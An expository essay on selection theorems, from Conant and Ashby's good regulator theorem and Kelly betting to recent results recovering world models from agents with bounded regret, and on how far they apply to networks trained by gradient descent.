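# How far selection theorems constrain what gradient descent produces

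## What selection theorems claim and why trained networks may escape them

A selection theorem is a mathematical result about the structure a system will have if some process selects it for performing well in a broad class of environments. The process may be natural selection among animals, competition among firms, or the training of a neural network. Most known theorems concern agents, which are systems that observe their surroundings and act on them. Their conclusions include "the agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility" and "the agent has a world model", meaning information sufficient to predict, within a stated error, how the environment responds to actions.

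AI safety researchers took an interest in selection theorems because nobody directly designs the internal workings of a modern AI system. Engineers train a network until it performs well, but they know much less about how it works than about how well it performs. A theorem that let engineers infer internal structure from performance would close part of that gap. But most selection theorems assume perfect performance, while networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method, make mistakes and were trained on only some of the situations they could face. Researchers therefore disagree about how much, if anything, the theorems imply about real networks.

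### What counts as a selection theorem

The term "selection theorem" comes from *Selection Theorems*, a 2021 post by John Wentworth on the forum LessWrong. He defines it as a result about the "type signature" of the agents that a process will favour in some broad class of environments. "Type signature" is borrowed from programming, and here it covers an agent's main components (such as a goal or a world model), the inputs and outputs that pass between them, and how this abstract description maps onto the brain or network that implements the agent.

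A theorem can count as a selection theorem even if it involves no selection process. It may instead describe a property of optimal systems, of most optimal systems, or of "broad" optima, which survive small changes to the system. For example, the proofs of the coherence theorems, a common foundation for models of rational agents, do not refer to evolution or training. These theorems concern an agent that accepts or declines bets. They show that for any strategy not equivalent to maximising expected utility, some other strategy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. The Kelly criterion comes closer to real selection. Among traders who bet repeatedly and can stake their whole wealth each time, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth achieve the highest long-run growth with probability 1.

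Even if another strategy dominates a given one, concluding that we won't see the dominated strategy requires an extra premise, which Wentworth spells out in *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021). If the space of strategies is rich enough and the selection process can find the dominating ones, then selection should produce a strategy that fits the theorem, at least approximately. The theorem's assumptions must also fit the process, and they can fail in surprising cases. Financial markets make the kind of bets that the coherence theorems describe, and they are the standard example of a system that no rival strategy dominates, yet a market as a whole is not equivalent to a single expected-utility maximiser. Wentworth attributes this to internal state that nobody can bet on, which the theorems tacitly assume away. Agents trained on games often have internal state too, as Wentworth points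 out in the discussion under *Selection Theorems*.

### The good regulator theorem

The result that bears most directly on world models, Conant and Ashby's (1970) *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, also has the most misleading title. Conant and Ashby considered a system whose state S varies at random, a regulator that responds with an action R, and an outcome Z that S and R jointly determine. For a thermostat, S is the weather, R is heating, cooling or doing nothing, and Z is the room's temperature. They counted regulation as successful when the outcome's entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the outcome never changes. They proved that in the simplest regulators that reach this minimum, the action is a function of the system's state, R = h(S), so the simplest optimal thermostat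 always does the same thing in the same weather.

Conant and Ashby's requirement that a regulator be the "simplest" excludes only needless randomness. If a house has two equally good heaters, a thermostat that chooses between them by coin toss keeps the room just as steady as one that always uses the same heater, but they exclude the coin-tossing thermostat as unnecessarily complex. Their criterion for good regulation is low outcome entropy, which doesn't measure whether the temperature is comfortable. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives an example from an earlier primer of a thermostat that is useless because it reliably holds a room at 350 °F, even though its outcome entropy is very low.

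Conant and Ashby concluded that model-making was no longer optional, and that a living brain, so far as it regulates successfully and efficiently, must learn by forming models of its environment. The theorem does not prove this, because a function that takes the same value for every input can satisfy it. For example, a deep cellar might stay at 12 °C in all weather as long as nobody heats or cools it. The best policy, meaning the map from what an agent has observed to its actions, is then always to do nothing. This constant policy is a function of the weather, so it satisfies the theorem, but it carries no information about the weather. *A Straightforward Explanation* concludes that the theorem is better read as a result about random variables and entropy than as one about models.

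*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) identifies another fault in the original theorem's proof, which gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so a regulator that merely copies its input counts as a model. This is easy to repair, but the repaired theorem shows only that an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise is equivalent in behavior to one that first works out the system's state and then acts on it. The regulator need not follow those steps internally.

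In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) agree that the 1970 paper does not prove the claim in its title, and they prove a more general replacement. They call an agent a good regulator if there is some non-empty set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. For a thermostat, the acceptable states might be those with the room between 19 and 25 °C. An observer can consistently interpret any such agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them on its sensory input. These beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation, and another observer might attribute different ones. The model may also be trivial, which the theorem has to allow because many simple artificial creatures carry out tasks with no apparent model.

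Wentworth's repaired theorem reaches a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions. Suppose an agent hears a weather report in the morning, keeps some notes, and learns only later which decision it faces. If the decision is always whether to carry an umbrella, and an umbrella is worth carrying whenever rain is more likely than not, the notes need not distinguish a 60% chance of rain from a 70% chance. If the agent may also have to accept or decline a bet that costs 65 cents and pays a dollar if it rains, the notes must distinguish them. If bets at every price are possible, the notes must determine the exact probability. Suppose also that the agent stores no more than it needs. Wentworth proves that the stored information is then equivalent to the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that the morning's evidence implies for the state of the world. The theorem assumes optimal decisions, information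 that arrives in stages, minimal memory, and a set of tasks varied enough that any two different posteriors require different behaviour on at least one of them.

### How gradient descent trains a network

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that engineers choose a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and then use an optimisation algorithm to try to make the loss small. Gradient descent starts from random parameters. It computes how much a tiny increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss (these slopes together form the gradient), moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. In symbols, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters,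 L is the loss and η is the step size.

A network with one parameter, w, can illustrate gradient descent. Its output is w times its input, and its only training example pairs the input 2 with the desired output 6, so the best w is 3. The loss is the squared error, (2w − 6)². If w starts at 1 and the step size is 0.05, the initial loss is 16 and the first step moves w to 1.8. The second moves it to 2.28. Each step removes 40% of the remaining distance, so w approaches 3 without ever reaching it.

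Real networks can have billions of parameters or more, and engineers usually estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples at a time, which makes each step noisy. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives rewards, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make rewarded actions more likely, without example answers to imitate.

Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best possible parameters. It can settle in a local minimum, where every small change makes the loss worse even though some distant setting is better. According to O'Reilly's *The hard thing about deep learning*, finding the true optimum is computationally intractable in general, but practitioners mostly ignore this, run as many steps as time allows, and get results that are good enough. They often stop earlier, once performance on data held back from training stops improving, when the training loss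 may still be falling steeply. The loss is also frequently a substitute for what they want to improve. Someone who wants few misclassified photographs, for example, has to minimise a smoother quantity, because a count of errors has no useful slope.

### From the theorem to the network

Applying a selection theorem to a trained network requires four inferences: from optimal to nearly optimal, from performance on all tasks to performance on the training distribution (the situations that occur in training and how often each occurs), from behaviour to mechanism (the computation that produces the network's outputs), and from "selected" to "reached by gradient descent". Each inference can fail while the others hold. The example of the agent with the weather report illustrates the differences.

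The first gap is that trained networks may be imperfect. Suppose reports of 60% and 70% are equally common and the agent's notes lump them together. It will then give the same answer to the 65-cent bet after both reports, and will be wrong half the time, at an expected cost of 5 cents per wrong answer. If such bets make up one task in a hundred, the lumping costs it a fortieth of a cent per task on average. A theorem about optimal agents rules out this agent, but a theorem that tolerates even a very small shortfall may not. Lumping 10% with 90% would cost an average of 20 cents on every 50-cent bet, so a tolerant theorem could still rule out gross errors about matters that come up often. I take this to be the least worrying of the four gaps, since an obvious kind of theorem would fill it.

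Limited data is harder to get around. If no bet in training costs between 60 and 70 cents, lumping those two reports together doesn't lower an agent's payoff, so the agent can be exactly optimal on its training distribution without distinguishing them. Wentworth's theorem assumes that the environment provides a rich set of tasks, and someone has to check that assumption for each training set. Assuming more varied tasks makes a theorem easier to prove but reduces the number of real systems it covers.

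Two agents can place identical bets through different mechanisms, one by calculating the probability of rain and the other by finding each report in a lookup table. Wentworth presents the repaired regulator theorem as a result about what an agent must do internally. Adam Shimi, who analysed the research programme soon after Wentworth proposed it, classed the theorem with the coherence theorems as a constraint on behaviour only, requiring that the agent be able to remember the relevant data. Shimi's reading seems safer for neural networks. The theorem assumes a separate, narrow memory between the morning report and the bet, and characterises what passes through it. A network that can reread the whole report when the bet arrives has no such bottleneck, so the theorem does not determine how it works internally.

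A dominance argument compares a strategy with every rival, however different, whereas gradient descent compares the current parameters only with slight variations on them. If a maze-running agent has never stumbled on a shortcut, training doesn't push it towards the shortcut, however much time that would save. The post *Optimisation selective versus predictive* lists gradient descent among selective processes. One commenter objects that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no competition and no step that accepts some candidates and rejects others. Another replies that one can regard it as selecting among all the possible small steps, and that both gradient descent and natural selection work locally, with little or no foresight. The reply is fair, but the dominance theorems concern selection among finished agents rather than among small steps.

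### Why the inference is worth wanting

Wentworth's interest in trained networks comes partly from frustration with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside them. Researchers who work out some of the structure in one network have to redo much of that work for the next, and more of it when the architecture changes. Selection theorems might make the findings transferable. After finding a structure in one network, a researcher would use a theorem to infer which feature of the environment produced it, then use the same theorem to predict the corresponding structure in a different network trained in an environment with that feature. Wentworth also hopes the theorems will help researchers find agents with goals of their own inside trained systems. In the comments on *Selection Theorems*, he describes the present obstacle as not even knowing what kind of thing to look for.

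For Shimi, the more general attraction was that researchers can test a theorem's predictions about internal structure now, even though nobody can yet experiment on future AI systems. They can check whether the assumed selection pressure exists in a given training run, whether the predicted structure appears, and whether systems without it are just as easy to find. Shimi expected that any such theorem would have to be probabilistic, covering most of the systems a process favours, because some ad hoc system without the structure will nearly always perform well too. Wentworth also considers empirical checks useful, and most useful when the theorem fails.

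DragonGod, reviewing Wentworth's post, compared the hoped-for theorems to results in the theory of algorithms. Any method that sorts a list of n items by comparing pairs needs on the order of n log n comparisons in the worst case, regardless of the hardware or programming language. DragonGod argued that selection theorems could likewise abstract away from the details of training and survive changes in how people build AI. The comparison is good, but it also shows a weakness of such theorems, because the sorting bound only covers methods that sort correctly. Trained networks are more like methods that sort approximately. If each item may end up out of place by up to a fixed fraction of the list's length, a method can sort with a number of comparisons proportional to n.

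Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, made the sceptical point by asking whether there were approximate versions of the selection theorems. Kwa had not seen anyone discuss them but thought they might be easy to prove, and sketched some examples. In one, a trader whose strategy differs from Kelly betting by at least ε would almost surely fall behind at a rate that depends on ε. In another, an approximately optimal regulator would be equivalent to something that approximately models its environment. Kwa reviewed Wentworth's post about two years after it appeared and still called it valuable. But Kwa noted that little research on selection theorems had followed, and wondered whether the problem was too hard for the field at that stage. More recent theorems, including those in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), replace optimality with a bound on regret, which measures how far a policy's performance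 falls short of the best possible.

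## Theorems that recover a world model from an imperfect policy

A system can perform almost optimally without having almost the optimal structure, which makes selection theorems harder to extend to imperfect systems. Kelly betting is a simple example. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) considers a gambler who bets repeatedly at even odds and wins each bet with probability q. If the gambler stakes a fixed fraction f of their wealth, it grows in the long run at a rate of q log(1 + f) + (1 − q) log(1 − f) per bet. The best fraction is f = 2q − 1. A gambler who wins 60% of the time should therefore stake 20%, and their wealth will grow by about 2.0% per bet. One who stakes only 15% still gets about 1.9%, losing roughly 6% of the growth rate.

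A 15% stake would be exactly right for someone who wins 57.5% of the time, so the cautious gambler is in effect betting on a slightly wrong probability. This hardly slows the gambler's growth, because the growth rate is nearly flat around its peak. The shortfall grows with the square of the error in the stake, so a gambler within 1% of the best growth rate can still have a stake that is 2 percentage points off. On this bet, the trader in Thomas Kwa's sketch, whose stake is off by ε, would fall behind at a rate of only about ε²/2.

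Selection this weak acts slowly. If the two gamblers bet on the same outcomes, the one who stakes 15% is still ahead nearly 40% of the time after 100 bets, and about one time in six after 1,500. In *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, Wentworth finds the Kelly criterion especially interesting because it only predicts which traders selection will favour and gives no reason to want to maximise log wealth. A gambler may also prefer caution for reasons that the growth rate leaves out. According to the post *Never Go Full Kelly*, a gambler who stakes 20% loses about half their wealth after three losses in a row, which happens about once every 24 bets.

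A different task would expose the cautious gambler's error more clearly. Suppose a ticket costs 58 cents and pays a dollar if the gambler wins. If the true win probability is 60%, the ticket is worth buying, but a gambler who estimates 57.5% will decline it and give up an expected 2 cents. When tickets are offered at every price, the largest expected loss is proportional to the error in the gambler's probability rather than to its square. If an observer knows that the gambler never loses more than a cent in expectation at any price, the observer can infer the gambler's probability from the highest price they accept, and it will be within about one percentage point of the truth. The theorems in this section use the same method, assuming a limit on regret across a large family of tasks and recovering the environment's probabilities from the point where the agent's choice switches.

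### Bounded regret when conditions change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, applied this method to agents that make a single decision, such as a doctor sorting patients by risk. A causal model of the doctor's situation consists of a graph of which variables (treatments, diseases, symptoms) directly influence which others, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Conditions may change in a way the doctor knows about, such as when the doctor moves to a ward where every patient has received a drug that cures some diseases and has side effects. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's expected utility stays within δ of the best achievable after every such change to any of the variables, and after every random mixture of changes.

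They prove that, for almost all decision problems of this kind, the agent's decisions then determine an approximate causal model. The model is exact when δ is zero. For small δ, its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may omit some weak causal links. To extract the model, an observer adjusts the proportions of a mixture of changes until the agent's decision flips, then calculates the underlying probabilities from the proportions at that point.

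The assumption about changes is very demanding because it covers every variable that affects the outcome, including those the agent never observes. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model. Their theorem also applies only where the agent's decision does not affect the environment. This includes image classification but excludes most of what people call agents, such as a robot whose movements change what it faces next. They think the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs.

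### Agents that act over many steps

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents whose actions do change the environment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation because the world is its own best model, and many engineers have since trained capable agents without building a model into them. Richens and colleagues ask whether such agents must learn one anyway.

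The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A world model is a set of estimates of all these transition probabilities, each within a stated error. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions.

The agent receives a goal and must act to achieve it. The simplest goals are to reach one of a given set of states, or to take a given action there, either now, at the next step, or eventually. Richens and colleagues build longer goals by putting simple ones in order, and they call the number of steps the goal's depth, n. They also allow goals with alternatives, and give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine by carrying out a fixed series of operations or find an engineer.

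A policy here maps the history so far and the goal to an action. The theorem assumes that the policy's failure rate is at most δ, meaning that its probability of achieving each goal of depth n or less is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. If a perfect robot would get the machine fixed half the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 45% of the time. This assumption is only about the probability of success, so the agent need not have consistent preferences or plan in any particular way.

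### How an observer extracts the probabilities

Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door that opens 30% of the time when the robot pushes it. An observer who doesn't know this figure can find it by giving the robot a goal that can be met in two ways. The robot can start by pushing, wherever it is, and must then try the door 25 times and get it open at most k times. Or it can start by waiting one step, and must then try the door 25 times and get it open more than k times. The first move only shows which option the robot has chosen.

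After that move the robot can't influence the count, because whichever alternative it picked, it has to return to the door and push, and each push succeeds with the same probability. The number of successes therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. With 25 attempts and a 30% chance of success on each, the probability of at most 6 successes is 34%, of at most 7 is 51%, and of at most 8 is 68%. A perfect robot begins by waiting when k is 6 or less and by pushing when k is 7 or more. An observer who raises k one step at a time sees the switch at 7 and estimates the probability as 7/25, or 0.28.

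A robot with a failure rate of up to 10% may pick the less likely alternative if it is at least 90% as likely as the other. At k = 7 the probabilities are 51% and 49%, so the robot can choose either. At k = 8 they are 68% and 32%, so it has to begin by pushing. For this door, the robot's imperfection can therefore move the switch only between k = 7 and k = 8, which gives an estimate of 0.28 or 0.32.

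The observer needs only the robot's first action for each value of k, so the robot never has to carry out the 25 attempts. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome yields the whole model. The procedure works for every agent and environment that meet the assumptions, however the agent was built or trained. A robot that gave the same answer for every k would fail badly on some of these goals, so the theorem requires more of the agent than Conant and Ashby's, which a thermostat that always does nothing can satisfy.

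### The error bound and rare events

Each attempt at the door uses two steps of the goal, one to return and push and one to get the required outcome. With the opening move, 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. For agents whose failure rate is at most δ on goals of depth n, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate differs from the true probability P by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

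With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error for an event of probability 0.5 is at most about 0.105. The bound is loose because the proof uses a version of Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every probability distribution and so ignores the specific shape of the binomial. For the sticky door, the bound is 0.097 but the actual error is 0.02. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus a term proportional to 1/n.

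Deeper goals can compensate for a high failure rate. Raising δ from 0.1 to 0.9 triples the bound, and making the goals about nine times as deep brings it back down. For any δ below 1, deep enough goals yield a model as accurate as one likes. Even an agent that does only a hundredth as well as the best possible one must therefore encode an accurate model if it maintains that performance on deep enough goals.

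Even a 90% failure rate is a hard standard to meet on very long goals, because a modest error about a single door can cause almost total failure. Suppose a robot acts as if the sticky door opened 35% of the time, and the goal involves 2,500 attempts. If it can aim for either at most 850 successes or more than 850, it will aim for more than 850. The true probability of getting more than 850 is below 1 in 100,000.

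For an event with probability 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.021, roughly twice the event's probability. The table gives the bound for more and less common events, again with δ = 0.1, and the depth needed to reduce the error to half the event's probability.

| True probability | Largest error at depth 51 | Error as a share of the probability | Depth needed for an error of half the probability |
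|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 21% | about 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 63% | about 80 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 210% | about 880 |
| 0.001 | 0.0067 | 670% | about 8,900 |

An event with a probability of 0.01 has a 78% chance of never happening in 25 attempts. A perfect agent will therefore always pick "at most k", even when k is zero, just as it would if the event were impossible. The observer's estimate is then zero, as it is for any event with a probability below about 2.5%. This error does not come from the looseness of the bound. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited horizon, may need only a sparse model covering the more common transitions.

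That conclusion holds for an agent known to be good at the counting goals, which are all that the proof uses. An agent that met the full definition would have to know somewhat more, since it must do well on every goal up to depth n, including goals that aim at the rare event. If one button opens a safe once in a hundred presses and another never does, an agent told to have the safe open at the next step must press the first, because pressing the second would give it a 100% failure rate on that goal. So it has to distinguish the rare event from an impossible one, at least when its choice of action affects whether the event can happen.

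The weakness matters for the application of the theorem that Richens and colleagues most want, which is to extract world models from capable agents and use them to check whether the agents' plans are safe. Many of the accidents this check should catch are unlikely on any single occasion, and at moderate depths the extraction procedure would estimate their probability as zero.

### What the agent has to be good at

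Although the theorem assumes competence on all goals up to depth n, its proof uses only a small family of them for each transition. Richens and colleagues see this as a strength, because it means a few simple tasks can, in principle, require enough knowledge for an agent to plan for any other goal in the same environment. They suggest that this might explain how general abilities emerge from narrow training. They also conclude that an agent cannot be trained to generalise to long tasks without learning a world model.

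But these tasks are unusual in that they ask an agent to bet on how often an event will occur in a long series of attempts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), which extends the theorem to randomised policies and hidden states, observes that these goals depend on judging which of two events is more likely, not on moving intelligently around the world. A delivery robot might be excellent at delivering parcels and very bad at such bets, and the proof would then recover nothing from it. To apply the theorem to a trained network, someone would have to show that the network accepts goals of this form and does well on them for each transition of interest, which good scores on ordinary tasks do not establish.

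Applying a selection theorem to a trained network takes four inferences. This theorem largely justifies the one from optimal to nearly optimal performance, but it assumes a lot about the range of tasks, which makes the inference from the training distribution to all tasks harder. It also doesn't show whether the agent uses the recovered model internally, because the observer works only from the agent's choices.

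The model that an observer recovers this way also contains less than the causal model from the 2024 theorem. Suppose each state of the environment consists of two variables, such as whether a machine is hot and whether its alarm is on. Transition probabilities specify how likely each combination is at the next step, and an agent can plan perfectly for any goal with those alone. But they generally don't determine whether the heat sets off the alarm or the alarm circuit heats the machine, which an agent needs to know if it has to cope with somebody disconnecting the alarm. Richens and colleagues infer that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

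### Agents that look only one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also prove that a purely short-sighted agent need not have a world model. Even if the agent is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step", its policy places no limit on any individual transition probability, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

An agent with one-step goals only has to compare actions. If its goal is to get through one of two doors at the next step, it must know which door is more likely to open, but its choice is the same whether the probabilities are 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have identical effects. Every policy is optimal there for one-step goals, whatever the probabilities are, so an observer can't rule out this environment by watching the agent. But an observer can also have an agent choose between longer goals that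 depend on how often an event does or doesn't happen over many attempts, and work out the event's probability from those choices.

The theorem still allows short-sighted agents to know something about their environment. Where actions differ in their effects, an optimal one-step agent has to rank them correctly for every set of target states, and those rankings contain a good deal of information about the environment. But they don't provide estimates with a guaranteed error bound, so they aren't a world model in that sense.

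### An experiment with agents that break the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction procedure in an artificial environment with 20 states, 5 actions and randomly generated transition probabilities. Each action in each state could lead to at most five states. They trained the agents on records of 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions, with ten agents for each length. They then queried the agents on goals of depth 10 to 600, using a simpler version of the procedure that compares unbroken runs of an outcome with unbroken runs of its absence.

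Every group of agents failed totally on some goals at every depth (δ = 1), so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models. The mean error in the transition probabilities was 0.171 for agents trained on 500 steps and queried at depth 10, and 0.031 for those trained on 10,000 steps and queried at depths of 200 or more. The deeper the goals agents could handle with an average failure rate of 4%, the more accurate their models were. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem's bound.

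Small errors in an agent's model can cause these total failures. An agent trained on 500 steps has tried each action in each state only about five times, so it has probably never seen an outcome that occurs 5% of the time. Suppose it treats that outcome as impossible and has to choose between getting it on a single attempt and going 300 attempts without it. It will choose the second, which has a probability of about 1 in 5 million, over the first, which has a probability of 5%. Its failure rate on this goal is effectively 100%, although its model is wrong by only 0.05 for that outcome. The failure rate on the worst goal is a poor guide to how accurate a model is overall. The 2025 theorem doesn't cover agents that do well only on average, but later theorems do.

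The experiment provides much weaker evidence about whether agents acquire models in the first place, because all the agents were built to have them. They estimated the transition probabilities from their training data and planned using those estimates. The extraction procedure had no access to the estimates, but a rough calculation suggests that it recovered them almost perfectly. An agent trained on 10,000 steps has tried each action in each state about 100 times on average, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials gives an average error of about 0.03, very close to the error that remained. Most of that error probably came from the agents' limited data and very little from the extraction.

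Results from one small environment show that the procedure can work when the theorem's assumption fails, but not how often it would work elsewhere. Random actions gave these agents roughly even experience of all their possible actions, whereas an agent that learns by pursuing rewards spends most of its time on whatever has already brought reward. A more informative test would be to run the procedure on networks trained by reinforcement learning with no model built in. Richens and colleagues point out that agents of roughly the right kind already exist, trained to follow goals written in the same formal language.

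### How much a single goal reveals

Most agents do not have to handle thousands of goals like those in the 2025 theorem, which Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider unnatural. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, they ask what an observer can learn from an agent that pursues one ordinary goal. They use the same kind of environment as the 2025 theorem. The agent's goal is to maximise reward, where each state has a fixed reward and at least two states have different rewards. Its policy is a table that lists one action for each state.

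The observer starts by treating all possible transition probabilities for the environment as equally likely. Learning which policy is optimal lets the observer rule out every environment in which some other policy would be better. Harwood and colleagues prove that this provides exactly N log₂ M bits of information, where N is the number of states and M the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. The result is the same for every such reward function and holds whether the agent maximises its total reward over a fixed period, its long-run average reward, or a sum that gives less weight to later rewards.

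The proof uses the fact that, for any two policies, swapping the effects of the actions on which they differ turns each environment where the first is optimal into one where the second is optimal. Each of the 5²⁰ possible policies is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments, and ties are rare enough to ignore. Learning the optimal policy narrows the possible environments by a factor of 5²⁰, which is 46 bits. No policy of this type could carry more information, because it consists of only 20 choices among five actions.

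But 46 bits is only about a fortieth of a bit for each of the 1,900 independent probabilities needed to specify the environment. An agent can therefore be perfect at its only task while its behaviour reveals almost nothing about most of the environment. The result also covers agents that look one step ahead, as long as they might start in any state. Their behaviour reveals the same 46 bits, all about which actions are better than others, even though the 2025 theorem on short-sighted agents rules out estimating any individual probability.

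The argument depends on exact optimality. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information remains when a policy comes only within δ of the best performance. For a single reward function, there could be almost none. In a typical environment from their uniform distribution, with 20 states, 5 actions and rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, each action leads to a broad mixture of states, so the actions differ little in the reward they bring. By a rough calculation, a policy chosen at random would earn about 87% of the best possible average reward. A tolerance of 20% would therefore allow almost every policy, including ones chosen without regard to the environment.

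## Theorems for average performance, hidden states and memory

Richens and colleagues' 2025 theorem assumes an agent that never acts at random, always sees the full state of its environment, and stays within a fixed failure rate on every goal. Few trained networks fit this description. Reinforcement learning usually produces a policy that assigns a probability to each action and samples one. A robot with a camera can't see the full state of its environment, such as what is behind a door. A network that does well on average can still fail completely on some tasks, as the agents in Richens and colleagues' experiment did.

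Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that such unevenness is unavoidable. They prove that if an agent is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 100%, it does worse than that on some goal. The proof only covers agents that ignore their history and so can't track their progress through a long goal, which makes it weaker evidence about networks with a memory. Lu and colleagues therefore examine one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals about the sticky door, an accurate probability for that door can be worked out from its choices, even if it does badly elsewhere. With 25 attempts and a failure rate of 10%, their bound on the error is about 0.05, half that of the 2025 theorem. But the agent must still meet the standard on every goal used to examine that door.

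### Agents that act at random

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes extends the 2025 theorem to agents that randomise. Such agents can avoid learning. In the door example, exactly one of the two alternatives ("at most k" and "more than k") will come true, so a robot that picks one by tossing a coin succeeds half the time. Its failure rate is never above 50%, even though its choices don't depend on how often the door opens. Cifuentes therefore has to assume a failure rate below 50%, whereas the deterministic theorem allows any rate below 100%.

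Below that limit, the extraction method still works. A robot with a failure rate of up to 10% must begin by pushing at least 81% of the time when k is 8, and by waiting at least 79% of the time when k is 6. The observer looks for the value of k at which the more likely first move changes, either by asking the same question many times or by reading the probabilities from the network's output. The guaranteed maximum error for this door is about 0.18 instead of 0.10.

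Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. A counting goal with 25 attempts, written out in full, lists about 33 million acceptable sequences of outcomes. For deterministic agents with a failure rate below 50%, the proof needs only goals with two alternatives, an unbroken run of successes or an unbroken run of failures. The number of goals required then grows only in proportion to the number of attempts, which makes the agent's competence much easier to check.

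### Goals about things the agent cannot see

The theorem for random policies also holds when the agent sees only observations that may reveal nothing about the state. A blindfolded robot, for example, can wander at random after its first move. It can get from anywhere to anywhere and has no deadline, so it will eventually push the door 25 times, and the number of successes follows the same binomial distribution as before. Wandering is therefore optimal, and the robot needs to know how often the door opens only to choose its first move. Cifuentes points out that such a robot can achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has done so, and that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

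The result depends on goals that refer to hidden states. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, then the best policy is the same whatever the transition probabilities are. An observer can then learn nothing about those probabilities, even from an optimal agent's behaviour. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover in less extreme cases.

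### Regret as probability on the wrong bet

*What Capable Agents Must Know*, by Aran Nayebi, replaces worst-case regret with average regret. The proofs rest on a formula for bets with two sides. Suppose an agent has to say whether it will rain, and the probability of rain is p. The margin m is the distance between p and ½, and w is the probability that the agent picks the less likely side. Its regret, as a share of the best possible chance of success, is

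δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

If the chance of rain is 75%, the margin is 0.25 and w is multiplied by 2/3. An agent that bets against rain 30% of the time succeeds 60% of the time instead of 75%, so its regret is 20%. When the chance of rain is close to 50%, even an agent that always picks the wrong side loses almost nothing. Low regret therefore limits wrong bets only where the margin is fairly large.

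Nayebi applies this to the counting goals, averaging the regret over every transition and every value of k. Choose any cutoff γ between 0 and ½ for what counts as a large margin, and write c for 4γ/(1 + 2γ). If the average regret is at most δ̄ and each goal involves n attempts, the average error of the recovered transition probabilities is at most

√((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) / √n + δ̄/c + a term proportional to 1/n.

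The first term allows for the values of k at which the two alternatives are about equally likely, where regret is weak evidence of the agent's choice. With 2,500 attempts, an average regret of 2% and γ = 0.25, the bound is about 0.07. With 25 attempts, it is above 0.4 for every γ, which is too loose to be useful.

Averaging over all transitions also makes the assumption easy to satisfy in a large environment. With 1,000 states, the probabilities of moving to each add up to 1, so the average transition probability is 0.001. An agent that treats every particular outcome as impossible and always bets on "at most k" has an average regret of at most 0.1%, and its implied model has an average error of 0.001. It would pass a test that allowed 2% regret, although it has learned nothing about where its actions lead. A useful version of the test would have to give more weight to transitions that actually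 happen.

### Predictive states

When the state is hidden, different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations, so Nayebi asks instead what an agent must be able to predict. A test is a sequence of actions and an outcome the agent might then observe, such as pushing the door and seeing it open. Given the agent's history, each test has a probability of success, and the list of these probabilities is the agent's predictive state. The agent bets for or against the outcome, and the environment then carries out the test's actions regardless of the bet. Because the agent never has to choose those actions, the theorems apply at least as well to forecasters as to agents.

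Low average regret again limits wrong bets. If average regret is 2% and half of the bets have a margin of at least 0.25, the agent picks the wrong side of those bets at most 6% of the time. The theorem also requires a minimum share of confident bets on each side, which excludes agents that do well by always giving the same answer.

But even perfect bets of this kind don't reveal the predictive state. Nayebi's counterexample is essentially a machine with a blank screen that will soon show either 0s forever or 1s forever. Suppose the probability of 0s is 60% in one machine and 90% in another. On every test, the best bet is the same for both machines, because it depends only on whether the outcome is compatible with a run of 0s. An observer who sees all of a perfect agent's bets can tell that 0s are more likely, but not how much more likely.

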